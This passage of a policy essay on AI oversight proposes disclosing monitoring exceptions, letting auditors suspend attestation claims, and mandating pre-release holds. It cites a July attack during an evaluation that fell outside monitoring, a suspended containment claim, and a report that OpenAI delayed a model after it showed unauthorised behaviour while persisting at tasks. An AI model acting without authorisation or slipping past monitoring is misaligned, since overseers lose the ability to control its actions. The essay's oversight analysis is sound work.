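Publishing exceptions takes little effort and helps a great deal. Before the July attack, OpenAI's monitoring focused on models in internal use and on large training runs, which the company considered the riskiest work. It didn't cover every use of tools, and the attack happened during an evaluation. If OpenAI had attested that "we monitor our highest-risk work", the statement would have sounded reassuring and reflected the company's honest view. Adding "but not all evaluations" would have shown a careful reader where to ask questions.

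Publishing too much detail about exceptions could help an attacker. The public version can give their number and type, while the auditor and the regulator get the full list. Each exception should also have an end date and a named person responsible for removing it, or it may become standard practice.

An auditor can withdraw a certificate only if somebody tells them that something has gone wrong. The developer could promise to do so within 24 hours of discovering an incident. On 21 September, the auditor could then have suspended the claim about containment, and restored it after training had resumed and a repeat of the test had succeeded. Customers would check the certificate's current status in a public register, so an old copy on a company's website would no longer mislead them.

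Withdrawal works better when an auditor can suspend part of an attestation. An auditor who can only cancel the whole attestation may hesitate to do so, especially if the client pays for the audit. Suspending one claim for ten days is embarrassing for a developer but not ruinous, so an auditor is more likely to do it.

### A hold before release

A compulsory wait before an AI release would give outsiders time to object while they can still change the result. The standstill in public purchasing is the obvious precedent, but it depends on the losing bidder to object. An AI release has no such bidder, so somebody has to be appointed to that role.

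The United States has a weaker arrangement. In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Government testers could find a danger that the developer had missed, but the 30 days is only a maximum, and access alone would not let the government block a release. Similarly, a rival bidder would gain very little from reading a water company's contract before it was signed if the company did not have to wait for the bidder's objection. The government does have other ways to put pressure on a developer, so a voluntary framework may have more force than its terms suggest.

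Thirty days is also short for a thorough examination. METR took about two months to review part of an Anthropic risk report. A 30-day hold could work if the examiners had followed the model since its internal use began and needed the last month only to check the final version. If the developer changed the model substantially during that month, the 30 days would have to start again.

The European Commission's unused power suggests how to divide the burden of proof. A regulator that has to prove a model dangerous within 30 days will seldom manage it. It can much more easily establish that a required test is missing, or that the safety committee never approved the release. The hold should continue automatically until the developer corrects such omissions. Disputes over whether the safeguards are good enough need a different procedure, with expert opinions from both sides and someone with the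 authority to decide.

If each week of delay costs a developer $10 million, a 30-day hold costs about $43 million, and users go without any benefit the model would have brought in that time. The rule should therefore cover only the most capable models and make an exception for emergencies, such as when a model can repair a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

Companies can also hold back models on their own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. But outsiders can't object to releases that the company's own reviewers approve.

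A second, earlier hold would be most useful before employees start using a model outside the research environment, and a third could come during training. In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By December it was proposing shared rules under which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The thresholds could be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI hasn't said where the threshold should lie or what a developer would have to do to pass, and an auditor would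 need to know both before attesting that a company had waited when it should have.
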